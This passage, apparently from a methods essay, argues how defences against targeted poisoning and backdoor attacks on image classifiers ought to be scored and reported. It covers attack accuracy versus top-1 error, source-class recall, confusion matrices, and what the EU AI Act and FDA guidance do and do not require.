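The calculation is different for backdoors, because the tester measures ASR on separate images that carry the trigger. Giving ASR and error on clean images equal weight is appropriate if half of the inputs in real use carry a trigger and all errors are equally harmful, or if 1% carry a trigger and each error on those inputs is 99 times as harmful as an error on a clean one. Some systems could meet one of these conditions, but DER uses the same weights for every system.

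### Leaving the source class out of accuracy

The sum counts each attacked error twice, once in attack accuracy and again in top-1 error. Measuring accuracy only on the other classes can avoid this. *T-BFA* (Rakin, He and colleagues, 2020) did so for an attack that changes a finished model by flipping individual bits in a computer's memory. Flipping 27 bits made a model misclassify every image of a hen as a goose, while its accuracy on the other classes was 59.35%.

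Scoring the source class separately from the other classes also prevents gains on the source class from hiding losses on the others. If all of the roughly 490 extra errors with FedGT-Δ on CIFAR-10 were on the other nine classes, accuracy on those classes fell by 5.4 points, while top-1 accuracy fell by 1.59. The fall could be smaller, because the published scores don't show how many of the extra errors were horses misclassified as something other than deer.

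That gap is also a weakness of the method. A horse misread as a dog affects neither attack accuracy nor accuracy on the other classes. Source recall would count this error. *BackdoorBench* offers a similar measure for backdoors called robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model still classifies correctly.

Adding attack accuracy to the error rate on the other classes still weights errors implicitly. If the source class makes up a fraction p of the images, each source image misclassified because of the attack counts (1 − p) / p times as much as an error on an image from another class. That is 9 times with ten equal classes and 99 times if the source class makes up 1% of the images.

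### What regulators require

The main European and American rules for high-stakes systems don't require a particular score. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as published in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to declare, in the instructions for use, each system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. It also requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate. It doesn't name a metric for targeted errors or require accuracy figures for a system under attack, so a provider could declare top-1 accuracy alone.

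These duties don't apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amendment postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems in eight listed categories. The date for other high-risk systems, which probably include a skin-cancer classifier sold as a medical device, is August 2028. European Parliament Research also gives 2028 in its timeline of the Act as the year the law will take full effect.

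The US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. The guidance lists data poisoning among the cybersecurity risks and asks for performance results with confidence intervals, including for subgroups of patients. It doesn't specify a metric for targeted errors.

Regulators might still notice an attack on melanomas, because developers of diagnostic tests usually report sensitivity, the share of diseased patients the test identifies. If the test is for melanoma alone, sensitivity is the same as source recall. If it covers all skin cancers, the other cancers dilute the attack's effect on sensitivity, just as other classes dilute its effect on top-1 accuracy.

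### What a paper should publish

Readers can't apply their own costs to a paper that reports only attack accuracy and top-1 accuracy. They need the confusion matrix, which *BackdoorBench* already includes among its analysis tools. For CIFAR-10, each matrix has only 100 numbers, and larger ones can go in a supplementary file. A complete report would contain:

1. **The full confusion matrix for each defence, with and without an attack.** It should give counts, not only percentages.
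2. **The same matrices for the reference models.** These are the undefended model, with and without an attack, and the oracle.
3. **Results for each training run.** Averages and standard deviations of the two scores don't show whether runs with fewer attacked errors also had lower accuracy, which affects the uncertainty in any break-even cost ratio.
4. **Details of the attack.** Readers need the source and target classes, the number of malicious clients and the share of the source-class data they held.
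5. **For backdoors, a second matrix for images with the trigger.** It should include images from the target class in their own row, so that readers can leave them out of ASR.
6. **The rule for choosing a winner.** The authors should fix any cap, reference model or cost ratio before they see the results, and say how they chose each defence's settings.
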